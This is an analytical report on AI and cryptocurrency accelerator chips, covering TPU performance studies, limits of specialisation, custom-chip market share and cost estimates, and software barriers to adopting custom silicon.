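The first custom chips used about a fortieth of the GPU's energy per hash, although the GPU's transistors were four generations newer. The whole gain therefore came from specialisation, and it would have been larger with equal transistors. FPGAs also used less energy than GPUs, but they cost more per hash and took a year or two to repay the difference. Custom chips arrived 19 months after FPGAs.

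Between 130 nm and 16 nm the energy per hash fell by a further factor of about 75, mostly because of better transistors. Design still mattered. BitFury's chip, made on an older 55 nm process, used 0.8 joules per billion hashes, while 28 nm chips from HashFast and CoinTerra used more than 1.1. BitFury also reached the market months earlier, and both competitors went out of business. Taylor estimates that a mining machine earned 57 per cent of its lifetime income in its first three months, so a late chip lost most of its value.

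### Google's first TPU

Neural network designs change far more than SHA-256 does. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to handle the computation. Its engineers designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of the chip on six networks that represented 95 per cent of Google's inference work.

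"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" compared Google's TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor, made at 22 nm, and one die of Nvidia's K80 GPU, made at 28 nm. The TPU was also made at 28 nm, so its lead did not come from newer transistors. The table gives speeds relative to the Intel processor.

| Network | Type | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | fully connected | 2.5 | 41.0 |
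| MLP1 | fully connected | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| LSTM0 | recurrent (text and speech) | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| LSTM1 | recurrent (text and speech) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CNN0 | convolutional (images) | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| CNN1 | convolutional (images) | 2.7 | 71.0 |

When results were weighted by how much Google used each type of neural network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. For the whole server, performance per watt was 17 to 34 times that of the CPU and 14 to 16 times that of the GPU. Google's headline figure of 30 to 80 times leaves out the power used by the host computer.

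Much of the TPU's lead came from its number format. It did up to 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, while the K80 GPU die did at most 2.8 trillion floating-point operations. The TPU also kept more of its throughput under a deadline. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which forced the other chips to work on small groups of requests. Under that limit, the GPU reached 37 per cent of its maximum throughput and the TPU reached 80 per cent.

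The TPU's main weakness was its slow memory. On LSTM1 it ran at 2.8 trillion operations a second, 3 per cent of its peak, because it spent most of its time waiting for the network's weights (the numbers learned in training). Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the TPU would have been about three times as fast on average with the K80's faster memory.

The K80 was a weak baseline because its architecture dated from 2012. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) reported that Justin Johnson, a Stanford PhD student, objected to the comparison. Nvidia replied the same month that its newer P40 GPU handled twice as many requests as the TPU within 10 milliseconds. But the P40 was a 250-watt chip and the TPU a 75-watt chip, so even by Nvidia's figures the TPU did about 1.7 times as much work per watt, despite its older transistors.

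### The accelerator wall

Google compared chips from one period. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how specialised chips improve over successive generations, and how much of the improvement would survive if transistors stopped getting better. They split each reported gain in two:

reported gain = transistor gain × chip specialisation return

The transistor gain is the improvement that a chip's physical properties alone would predict. Whatever remains is the specialisation return, which includes better circuits, algorithms and software. To estimate the transistor gain, they built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs:

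1. Published scaling equations give the speed and energy use of a transistor at each node.
2. A curve fitted to the datasheets gives the number of transistors from the die area divided by the square of the node size. Doubling that ratio raises the count only about 1.84 times, because large chips are harder to fill.
3. A second set of curves gives the number of transistors that can switch at once within the chip's power budget.
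4. The model combines these into an expected throughput and an expected energy efficiency.

In the model, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm would have about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm if power were unlimited, but only about 300 times within 800 watts.

For Bitcoin chips, performance per square millimetre rose 510-fold between the first custom miners and the 16 nm ones. The transistor model predicts a 307-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for the designers' work. Results were similar in the other fields, except neural networks. The last two columns show the further gains that Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected for chips at 5 nm, which they took to be the last node.

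| Task and hardware | Reported speed gain | Specialisation return | Further speed | Further energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, custom chips | 510× per mm² | 1.7× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |
| Video decoding, custom chips | 64× | below 1× for the fastest | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Video games, GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Image recognition (AlexNet), FPGAs | 24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |

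A return below 1 means the newer video decoders made worse use of their transistors than the oldest one. The fastest had about 36 times as many transistors, and most of its speed came from running more copies of the same circuit in parallel.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute the pattern to the limited number of ways to map a fixed calculation onto hardware. Once designers have removed unneeded circuits, matched the number formats to the task and run everything possible in parallel, little is left to improve. In an article for SIGARCH, the computer architecture society, they call it a paradox that the best candidates for a custom chip, stable and highly parallel tasks, are also those on which designers run out of ideas soonest. Neural networks still had high returns because researchers kept finding new algorithms, such as a transform that computes small image filters with fewer multiplications.

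The ranges in the table are wide because the study fitted two curves to each field. The upper figure comes from assuming that performance keeps rising in proportion to transistor gains, and the lower one from assuming that it rises only with their logarithm. A projection of 3 to 130 times is too wide to plan a product with. The neural network data also covered only four years and only FPGAs.

The study's upper limit for Bitcoin mining was 82 billion hashes per joule, but it assumed that chips would not go beyond 5 nm, and foundries have since done so. Bitmain advertises its Antminer S23 Hydro, announced in 2025, at 9.5 joules per trillion hashes, or about 105 billion hashes per joule. Newer nodes may explain the higher figure, which would fit the argument that specialised chips still depend on better transistors.

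The wall applies to improvements on an existing custom chip, so it is weak evidence against building the first one. Custom miners eventually performed about 600,000 times better than a CPU per square millimetre. Improvements among custom chips account for a factor of 600, and the remaining factor of about 1,000 came from the switch from a CPU to custom silicon, which a field can make only once.

### Results since 2019

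Google's later TPUs suggest that AI chips had not reached the wall by 2020. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) report in *TPU v4* that the 7 nm TPU v4 delivered 2.7 times the performance per watt of the 16 nm TPU v3. They attribute about 40 per cent of the improvement to the manufacturing process and the rest to design. If the two gains multiply, the process contributed roughly 1.5 times and design 1.8 times in a single generation.

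The TPU's lead over GPUs, however, had shrunk. TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100 were both 7 nm chips from 2020, though the TPU's die was about 30 per cent smaller. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the TPU trained the language model BERT 1.15 times as fast as the A100 and the image model ResNet 1.67 times as fast. In Google's own tests, the A100 drew 1.93 times as much power as the TPU on BERT and 1.33 times as much on ResNet. If those power ratios also hold for the largest systems, the TPU did about 2.2 times as much work per watt on both tasks, compared with 14 to 16 times in 2017. Nvidia had added matrix circuits to its GPUs since then.

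*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates how much newer nodes contribute to AI performance when the design stays the same. It divides a program's running time into a part limited by memory bandwidth (b), a part limited by arithmetic (c) and a part limited by delays (l). Each part speeds up by its own factor:

speedup = 1 / (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l)

Between 12 nm and 3 nm, 6.7 times as much arithmetic fits in the same area and the clock can run 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5 times. Memory bandwidth depends on the memory chips and stays the same. If delay-limited work speeds up with the square root of the increase in density, it runs about 2.6 times as fast. A language model whose running time at 12 nm is 64% limited by arithmetic, 26% by memory bandwidth and 10% by delay would then run 2.9 times as fast overall.

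The model somewhat overestimates the gain from hardware. It predicted that the A100 would run BERT 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor and a recommendation model 1.8 times as fast, but the measured speedups were 2.1 and 1.2. *Defying Moore* also describes Galileo, a 12 nm design that would outperform Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100 on AI work. That result comes from modelling, and nobody has measured a manufactured Galileo chip.

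Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, modelled the eight nodes after 3 nm. They estimated that by the last of these nodes, chips would need at least 78 times the area and 117 times the manufacturing cost to keep performance rising at its past rate. They recommend adding a little flexibility to accelerators so that several tasks can share the same silicon.

### How specialised today's AI chips are

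Language models spend much of their time moving data, and most AI chips now on sale or in development are designed to address this problem. A model needs all its weights for every token it writes. The Substack essay *We wouldn't build a GPU today* gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which has to read 140 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's B200 reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second from its HBM, so one GPU can write at most 57 tokens a second for one user. It can serve many users with each pass through the weights, which raises total output but not the speed each user sees.

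Merchant GPUs keep the most flexibility, but their performance depends heavily on software and the system around them. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article by the investment firm Wing, reports that SemiAnalysis measured a B200 running the DeepSeek R1 model at 941 tokens a second in an eight-GPU server and at 4,130 in a rack that links 72 GPUs. R1 consists largely of small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A large rack can spread the experts across its GPUs and process many users' tokens together at each one. Wing also reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on one model between February and May 2026 after three software changes. Comparing chips when one has poor software can therefore create or hide an apparent gain larger than most hardware differences.

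**Matrix engines** such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium devote most of their arithmetic to large matrix multiplications but can run many kinds of neural network. Amazon said in December 2025 that its Trainium3 system delivers 4.4 times the computing performance of the Trainium2 system and four times the performance per watt. About half of the gain in computing performance comes from using more chips, 144 instead of 64. OpenAI's Jalapeño is similar to these chips. It delivers up to 1.9 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell, a lead about the same size as TPU v4's over the A100.

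**Transformer-only chips** specialise further by running only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. In June 2024 the start-up Etched announced one called Sohu, and claimed that a server with eight of them would produce over 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-weight model, against 23,000 for eight H100s. Etched said Sohu would use over 90 per cent of its peak arithmetic capacity, compared with about 30 per cent on a GPU. That would explain a factor of three in the claimed speedup, and the remaining factor of seven would have to come from fitting more arithmetic onto the silicon. These were the company's own figures, published before customers had the chip.

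**On-chip-memory designs** store weights beside the arithmetic units, where the chip can read them much faster. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens a second per user on Cerebras's service running Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. An Nvidia system of eight Blackwell GPUs reached 1,038, and Groq, another on-chip-memory company, reached 549. These figures measure speed for one user and are a poor guide to cost. At two bytes per weight, Llama 4 Maverick would fill the memory of about 19 Cerebras wafers. Groq's first chip held only 230 megabytes, so even at one byte per weight, a 70-billion-weight model would need more than 300 of them.

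Other companies mix the two kinds of memory. *Inference Blindness*, another Substack essay, describes d-Matrix's Corsair, which multiplies numbers inside its two gigabytes of on-chip memory. It reaches 30,000 tokens a second on a model with 70 billion weights, a figure that apparently comes from the company itself. The essay also describes a planned chip from MatX that would keep the weights on the chip and the growing record of the conversation in HBM.

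**Single-model chips** are the most specialised. Taalas's HC1, announced in February 2026, holds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in its circuits. The company reports about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, roughly 100 times the speed of an H100 on the same model, and says the system costs a twentieth as much to build as the alternatives and uses a tenth of the power. It acknowledges that the chip stores each weight in only three or six bits, which lowers the quality of the answers. A fair comparison would run the GPU with equally compressed weights.

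| Chip | What it can run | Result | Measured or claimed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | any parallel program | 941–4,130 tokens/s per GPU, DeepSeek R1 | SemiAnalysis, 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | many neural networks | 4× Trainium2 per watt | Amazon, 2025 |
| Etched Sohu | transformers | over 500,000 tokens/s per server, 70 billion weights | Etched, 2024 |
| Cerebras | many neural networks | 2,522 tokens/s per user, Llama 4 Maverick | Artificial Analysis, 2025 |
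| Taalas HC1 | one model | about 17,000 tokens/s per user, Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas, 2026 |

The rows use different models and count different things, so they can't be ranked. Wing notes that even for the same model, no design is cheapest at every speed. A GPU rack that serves many users slowly can cost less per token than a faster chip, but more when each user needs a quick answer.

*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) breaks down the efficiency gains still available to chips that store weights permanently. Moving from 6 nm to 3 nm would double their efficiency, an automated search for a better architecture would multiply it by two to three, and speculative decoding would multiply it by about 1.6, for a combined gain of roughly six to ten times. GPUs can also use newer nodes and speculative decoding (Rubin's results used the latter), so only the gain from the architecture search, which is modelled,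 is specific to these chips.

### When the workload changes

Google's own records show how quickly AI workloads change. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues give the share of TPUs that ran each type of network:

| Type of network | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and recommendation | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
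| Transformer | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The 2016 and 2020 figures cover inference, the 2022 figures cover training and the 2019 figures cover both, so part of the change reflects different uses. Still, transformers did not exist when Google designed its first TPU, and in 2022 they used more than half of Google's training chips.

The TPU stayed useful as neural networks changed because its designers built it for the networks they expected in 2015 and later, as well as for the voice search networks of 2013, and because almost every network needs matrix multiplication. The first TPU could only use integers. Google added floating-point arithmetic to the second generation so that it could train networks, and later concluded that some inference needs floating point too, as InfoQ's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Tensor Processing Units* (2022) reports. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) concludes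 from the TPU's example that specialisation in general stays attractive only while the targeted operation remains a large and stable share of the useful work.

Google does specialise more narrowly where this takes little chip area and power. TPU v4 has separate circuits for looking up entries in the huge tables that recommendation models use. Without them, these models run five to seven times slower. The circuits take about 5 per cent of the die and the power, so little of the chip would be wasted if recommendation models disappeared.

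The second-generation chip from Graphcore, a British start-up, had 900 megabytes of on-chip memory and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This design suited the networks of the late 2010s. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model announced in 2020 with 175 billion weights, would have filled the memory of nearly 400 such chips at two bytes per weight. In systems of the same size, TPU v4 ran BERT and ResNet more than four times as fast as Graphcore's chip, although its peak arithmetic rate was only 10 per cent higher. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024. The growth of models probably hurt the company, but it also had to compete with Nvidia's software.

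Other start-ups have closed for less clear reasons. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) cites reports that Untether AI shut down in June 2025 and that Esperanto wound down its chip business a month later. Cerebras relied on on-chip memory, as Graphcore did, but used a much larger piece of silicon, and its revenue grew from $25 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025, according to the blog post *Von Neumann Refuses to Die*.

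Changes within transformers can also reduce the advantage of a chip that runs only transformers. In the original design, the attention step, which compares each new token with all earlier ones, does little arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory, so researchers proposed special hardware to speed it up. DeepSeek's newer form of attention does more than 100 times as much arithmetic per byte, which suits an ordinary GPU. Expert sub-networks have also made the links between chips a more pressing limit. A chip designed to relieve the old attention bottleneck would still run the new models, but with much less of an advantage.

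Making an accelerator programmable reduces its efficiency. Stanford's Convolution Engine, a programmable unit for image processing, was 8 to 15 times as efficient as a processor with vector instructions, but two to three times less efficient than a fixed circuit. *Pushing the Limits of Accelerator Efficiency While Retaining Programmability*, by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Qualcomm, describes one programmable design that matched the speed of four special-purpose ones with up to four times the area and power. Changing an accelerator's settings also takes time, during which neither the accelerator nor the processor controlling it does useful work. *The Configuration Wall* (2025) shows that every option added to an accelerator therefore lowers its achievable performance unless the compiler compensates.

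Whether a fixed chip is a better choice than a programmable one depends on how long its workload lasts. If a programmable chip would stay useful for 36 months and a fixed chip does three times as much work per dollar, the fixed chip comes out ahead when its workload lasts more than 12 months. If it does only 1.3 times as much, the workload has to last almost 28 months. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when Taalas announced its chip for the model. If Taalas's claim of a 20-fold lower building cost is right, the chip would need less than two months of use to beat a system that lasts three years, before counting design and mask costs. Taalas also says it can turn a new model into silicon in about two months by changing only two metal layers, so its customers would replace their chips when they changed models.

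## Deployment data on custom AI accelerators

Nearly all the custom accelerators in large data centres are matrix engines, mainly Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Estimates of their share of AI hardware range from about an eighth to more than a quarter, depending on whether analysts count money, computing power or servers.

| Measure | Share held by custom chips | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
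| AI servers shipped | 27.8% | forecast for 2026 |
| Computing power sold | about 25% | Google's and Amazon's chips, to the end of 2025 |
| Spending on chips | under 14% | 2025, compared with Nvidia |

### Servers, computing power and money

The server figure comes from TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), which forecasts that GPU servers will make up 69.7 per cent of AI server shipments that year. In April, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) slightly lowered the forecast share for servers with custom chips because Meta's own chip was late.

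Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) also gives a forecast that shipments will grow by 44.6 per cent for custom chips and 16.1 per cent for merchant GPUs in 2026. Together with the January shares, those rates imply that custom chips had about 24 per cent of the market in 2025 and that the whole market is growing by about 23 per cent. TrendForce's January forecast was for market growth of more than 28 per cent, so the shipment growth rates probably come from an older edition of the forecast. In October 2025 TrendForce (2025) forecast market growth of just over 20 per cent.

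Server counts don't reflect how large or expensive each server is. TrendForce expected AI server revenue to rise by almost 48 per cent in 2025 but shipments by about 24 per cent, mainly because Nvidia had started selling whole racks.

The research group Epoch AI counts computing power instead. It converts each chip to "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then adds up the results. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million of them, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips add about 0.9 million. The count leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's chips, which Epoch AI says are far fewer.

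Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work. A seventh-generation TPU peaks at 4,614 trillion operations a second and an Nvidia Blackwell GPU at about 5,000 trillion. But SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs sustain about 90 per cent of their peak on transformers and GPUs 70 to 80 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. At those rates the TPU would do slightly more work than the GPU.

Custom chips have a much smaller share of spending because their owners pay less for them. Broadcom earned about $13 billion from custom accelerators in 2025. Amazon took about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year at an estimated cost of $4,000 each, or $4.4 billion in total. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was $111 billion in nine months.

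### How the estimates are made

Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI works backwards from Broadcom's accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps:

1. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and custom accelerators were about 65 per cent of it, or $13 billion.
2. Google accounted for roughly 90 per cent of that, or $12 billion.
3. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU version costs to make from the prices of wafers, HBM, packaging and other parts. It then divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin to get the price Google pays.
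4. It divides Google's spending by the average price, weighted by a guess at how many of each version Broadcom made.

Estimates of TPU deployment depend heavily on the assumed mix of chip generations. A budget of $12 billion would buy 2.9 million sixth-generation TPUs at $4,100 each, or one million of the seventh generation at $12,000. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), new assumptions about production mix and margins in January 2026 raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36 per cent but the estimated number of chips by only 5 per cent.

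The third step may also contain an error. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. Epoch AI counts HBM among Broadcom's costs, so if Google buys its own HBM, the model overstates the price of a TPU and understates the number sold.

Epoch AI initially estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from satellite images and analysts' reports, then cut the figure to 1.4 million when Amazon disclosed the total. Most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of two, and its *AI Chip Sales* describes Nvidia's figures as the most reliable.

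### Growth in 2026

Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter ended 2 August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and expected $21.7 billion for the next quarter. Custom accelerators made up 73 per cent of that revenue, or about $12.2 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Most of the rest came from networking chips.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is half the computing power of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI derives its TPU counts from Broadcom's revenue, so they do not independently confirm Broadcom's figures.

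Forecasts for the next few years differ more. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) combines estimates of foundry capacity with cloud companies' spending plans. Counterpoint expects ASIC shipments to triple between 2024 and 2027 and to exceed 15 million chips in 2028, passing shipments of data-centre GPUs. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects the company's AI revenue to reach $115 billion in 2027, more than nine times its 2024 level, and to double in 2028. The growth rates differ partly because newer chips cost more and Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking. Counterpoint also published its forecast in January, before Broadcom's customers had placed some of their largest orders.

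### Google and Amazon

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had the largest share, about a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs. The other four still relied mainly on Nvidia.

Google now also supplies TPUs to other companies. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to using up to a million TPUs. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported a further agreement for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. By September 2026 Broadcom planned to deliver one gigawatt of seventh-generation TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and five gigawatts of a newer version, the 8i, in 2027. Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators that year. In February, Meta was also in talks about using TPUs. If these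 sales continue, the TPU will be closer to a merchant chip than to a custom one.

Amazon designs Trainium through Annapurna Labs, an Israeli firm it bought in 2015. The 3 nm Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, and Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Trainium4 is due in late 2026 or early 2027 and will support Nvidia's NVLink connections, so customers will be able to mix the two companies' chips in one system.

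Anthropic also uses Trainium heavily. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, nearly all of it rented. Amazon had built two sites for Anthropic that held about a million Trainium2 chips, or roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents. If both estimates are right, more than half of Anthropic's computing power came from Amazon's chips, and any TPUs it used would make the total share from custom chips higher.

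### Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and China

Microsoft has had more trouble. Its first AI chip, Maia 100, reportedly never ran production AI services at scale. The successor, Maia 200, was delayed by about six months after OpenAI asked for design changes that made simulations unstable, and members of the chip team left. Microsoft deployed Maia 200 in January 2026, uses it to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and claims 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. It still buys chips from Nvidia and AMD.

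Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips to run inference for Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it announced four more generations by 2027, about one every six months. TrendForce reported delays a month later. In February Meta had also agreed to buy millions of AI chips from Nvidia, which it uses to train its largest models.

Tesla abandoned its Dojo training chip and disbanded the team in August 2025, after spending years on the project and designing a 7 nm processor with 50 billion transistors. Elon Musk said that "all paths converged to AI6", a later Tesla chip that Samsung will make. About 20 of the engineers left to found a start-up. Tesla and Microsoft could both afford a leading-edge design, so having enough money does not guarantee a chip that the company will use.

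OpenAI is the newest entrant. Broadcom says it has begun shipping OpenAI's Jalapeño and expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027.

China's best-known AI chips are closer to merchant chips, since Huawei and Cambricon sell them to other companies. Estimates of Huawei's output vary more than those for any US programme. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the broker Bernstein projected 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI suggests the lowest figure may include only chips made entirely in China. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2026 target for its main chip, the 910C, at 600,000 and the yield at around 20 per cent. Cambricon plans to triple its output to 500,000 chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, follows the US model and is developing its own chip with Broadcom's help. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent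 of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their main source of new capacity.

### Design partners and their fees

Most companies with their own AI accelerators hire another company to turn their architecture into a chip. Google designs the TPU's architecture, for example, and Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. TSMC makes about 99 per cent of the custom AI chips that the ten largest buyers use, according to Counterpoint.

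Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably about 60 per cent of the sale price, with a plausible range of 50 to 65 per cent. A seventh-generation TPU costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make and sells to Google for about $12,000, so Broadcom keeps roughly $7,000 per chip. If it sold 800,000 of these chips in a quarter, it would keep about $5.6 billion, more than nine times IBS's estimate for designing a 3 nm chip.

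Besides design work, Broadcom's fee covers high-speed links and other blocks that Broadcom has already tested, production management, and the risk of a bad yield. But the fee gives customers a strong reason to look for other suppliers. Google has hired the Taiwanese firm MediaTek for an inference version of its eighth-generation TPU, and Counterpoint describes MediaTek's pricing as more cost-effective. MediaTek is about a year late in reaching high volume, so Google has not saved much yet.

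Amazon does more of the design itself and pays its partners, Marvell and Alchip, less. Epoch AI reports that Trainium is much less lucrative for them than the TPU is for Broadcom. Marvell also worked on Microsoft's Maia.

Analysts disagree about how concentrated the design business is. Tom's Hardware says Broadcom and Marvell control about 95 per cent of it. Counterpoint expects Broadcom to have 60 per cent in 2027 and Marvell only 8 per cent as MediaTek and Alchip grow. If Counterpoint is right, competition should push fees down. Broadcom's accounts already show some pressure. Its gross margin, excluding some accounting charges, fell from 78 to 75 per cent in a year as lower-margin custom accelerators became a larger share of its sales. Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, which barely changed.

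### Why companies build their own chips

The prices suggest that companies use custom accelerators mainly to avoid Nvidia's profit margin. The table uses Epoch AI's central price estimates, and the last column divides price by peak speed.

| Chip | Price to the buyer | Speed (H100 = 1) | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 2025 | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | about $37,000 | about 2.5 | about $15,000 |
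| Google TPU, seventh generation | $12,000 | 2.3 | about $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | about $6,000 |

The comparison slightly favors the custom chips, because Nvidia's prices include some server parts and the custom prices exclude the cost of the owner's chip and software engineers. Even so, most of the price gap is margin. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to make, about $1,300 more than the TPU, yet it sells for about $25,000 more.

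The saving on a complete system is smaller because custom chips also need buildings, networks and electricity. Google estimates that its total cost of owning a seventh-generation TPU is about 44 per cent lower than for a comparable Nvidia server.

Design costs little compared with these sums. IBS estimated $590 million for a 3 nm chip. If Google spent that on one TPU design and bought 800,000 chips, about three months of shipments at the current rate, the design would add $740 to each chip, or 6 per cent of its price. Making design ten times cheaper would save about $660 per chip. Even if a B200 cost $22,800, the lowest price Epoch AI derives, each TPU would save Google $10,800, and Google would recover the design cost after about 55,000 chips, or roughly six days of shipments.

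Falling design costs also don't explain the timing of the growth in custom chips. Companies have bought more of them while moving to newer nodes, and IBS's estimate of design cost at 3 nm is nearly three times its estimate at 7 nm. Design cost matters more for Meta. If it made 100,000 copies of one MTIA chip, a $590 million design would add $5,900 to each, and releasing a new chip every six months leaves less time to make many copies. Cheaper design would probably lead to more versions and faster replacement before it led many new companies to start designing their own chips.

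Chip shortages are another reason to have a second source. Tan says demand for Broadcom's AI chips exceeds its 2027 forecast, and Meta and Microsoft are buying both custom and off-the-shelf chips. Custom chips need the same TSMC factories and HBM as Nvidia's, so they add little to the total supply, but they give the owner its own place in the queue for both.

Custom accelerators also give their owners leverage over Nvidia. SemiAnalysis argues that buyers benefit from TPUs even before using them, presumably because Nvidia offers better terms to customers who could switch. Nvidia has also responded by widening its product range. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) links this expansion to the cloud companies' own chip designs and describes a range that now includes LPUs, a separate type of chip for inference.

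Limited power may become a stronger motive for building custom chips. Counterpoint cites shortages of power and space as a reason to build chips for particular workloads, and Tan worries that customers' data centres won't be ready for the chips he could ship. A company with a fixed supply of electricity earns more from a chip that does more work per watt, whatever the chip costs. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell would be worth a lot to such a company. But a buyer could get a larger gain by waiting for Nvidia's Rubin, so limited power doesn't by itself favour a custom design.

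### Software as a barrier

Outside the companies that design them, few developers use custom chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI papers cite each type of chip and projects 49,339 citations for 2026, 91 per cent of them for Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site and found that only Google and a few others had trained on TPUs. Both measures miss developers that don't disclose their hardware, including some of the largest. Still, Nvidia's share of citations is higher than its share of computing power, which is about three quarters, and this is consistent with outside developers relying mainly on its chips.

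Much existing AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving a model to another chip means replacing or rewriting the kernels, then testing and tuning them again. Immature software held back Intel's Gaudi 3, a merchant accelerator, and Intel cut its 2024 shipment target by more than 30 per cent.

Rewriting code for a custom chip is easier to justify for a company that runs a few models at huge scale, because it can spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of chips. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers has to support whatever code they bring. This may be why custom chips have spread first to their owners' own services and then to a few very large cloud customers. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic was the only large outside user of Amazon's Trainium2.

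AI-written code could lower the barrier. The best evidence is still the kernels that OpenAI's Codex wrote for Jalapeño, but OpenAI makes both the chip and the coding model, and its engineers had full access to the hardware's documentation and designers. A customer renting another company's accelerator would have less access.

IBS estimates that the software for a 2 nm chip costs $314 million. Halving that cost would save $15,700 per chip for a company that makes 10,000 chips, but less than $200 per chip for one that makes 800,000. Nvidia and AMD can also use AI to improve their software, so a custom chip would become more competitive only if AI improved its software more than theirs.

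## Specialised chips and the pace of computing progress

When a buyer moves from a general-purpose chip to a custom one, the maker of the general-purpose chip has less money to develop the next version. If enough buyers leave, hardware could improve quickly for a few fields and stagnate for the rest.

### How CPUs paid for their own progress

Thompson and Spanuth set out this worry most fully in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018). A general-purpose technology is useful to so many people that its sales fund decades of improvement. Early computers served a few military and scientific customers, whose purchases paid for better chips. Better chips attracted more customers, whose purchases paid for further improvements. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster between 1971 and 2016.

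Electric motors, by contrast, went from general-purpose to specialised. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive various hand-powered appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. If universal motors had improved quickly, one design might have served every appliance, but powerful motors stayed expensive and manufacturers ended up fitting a different motor to each product.

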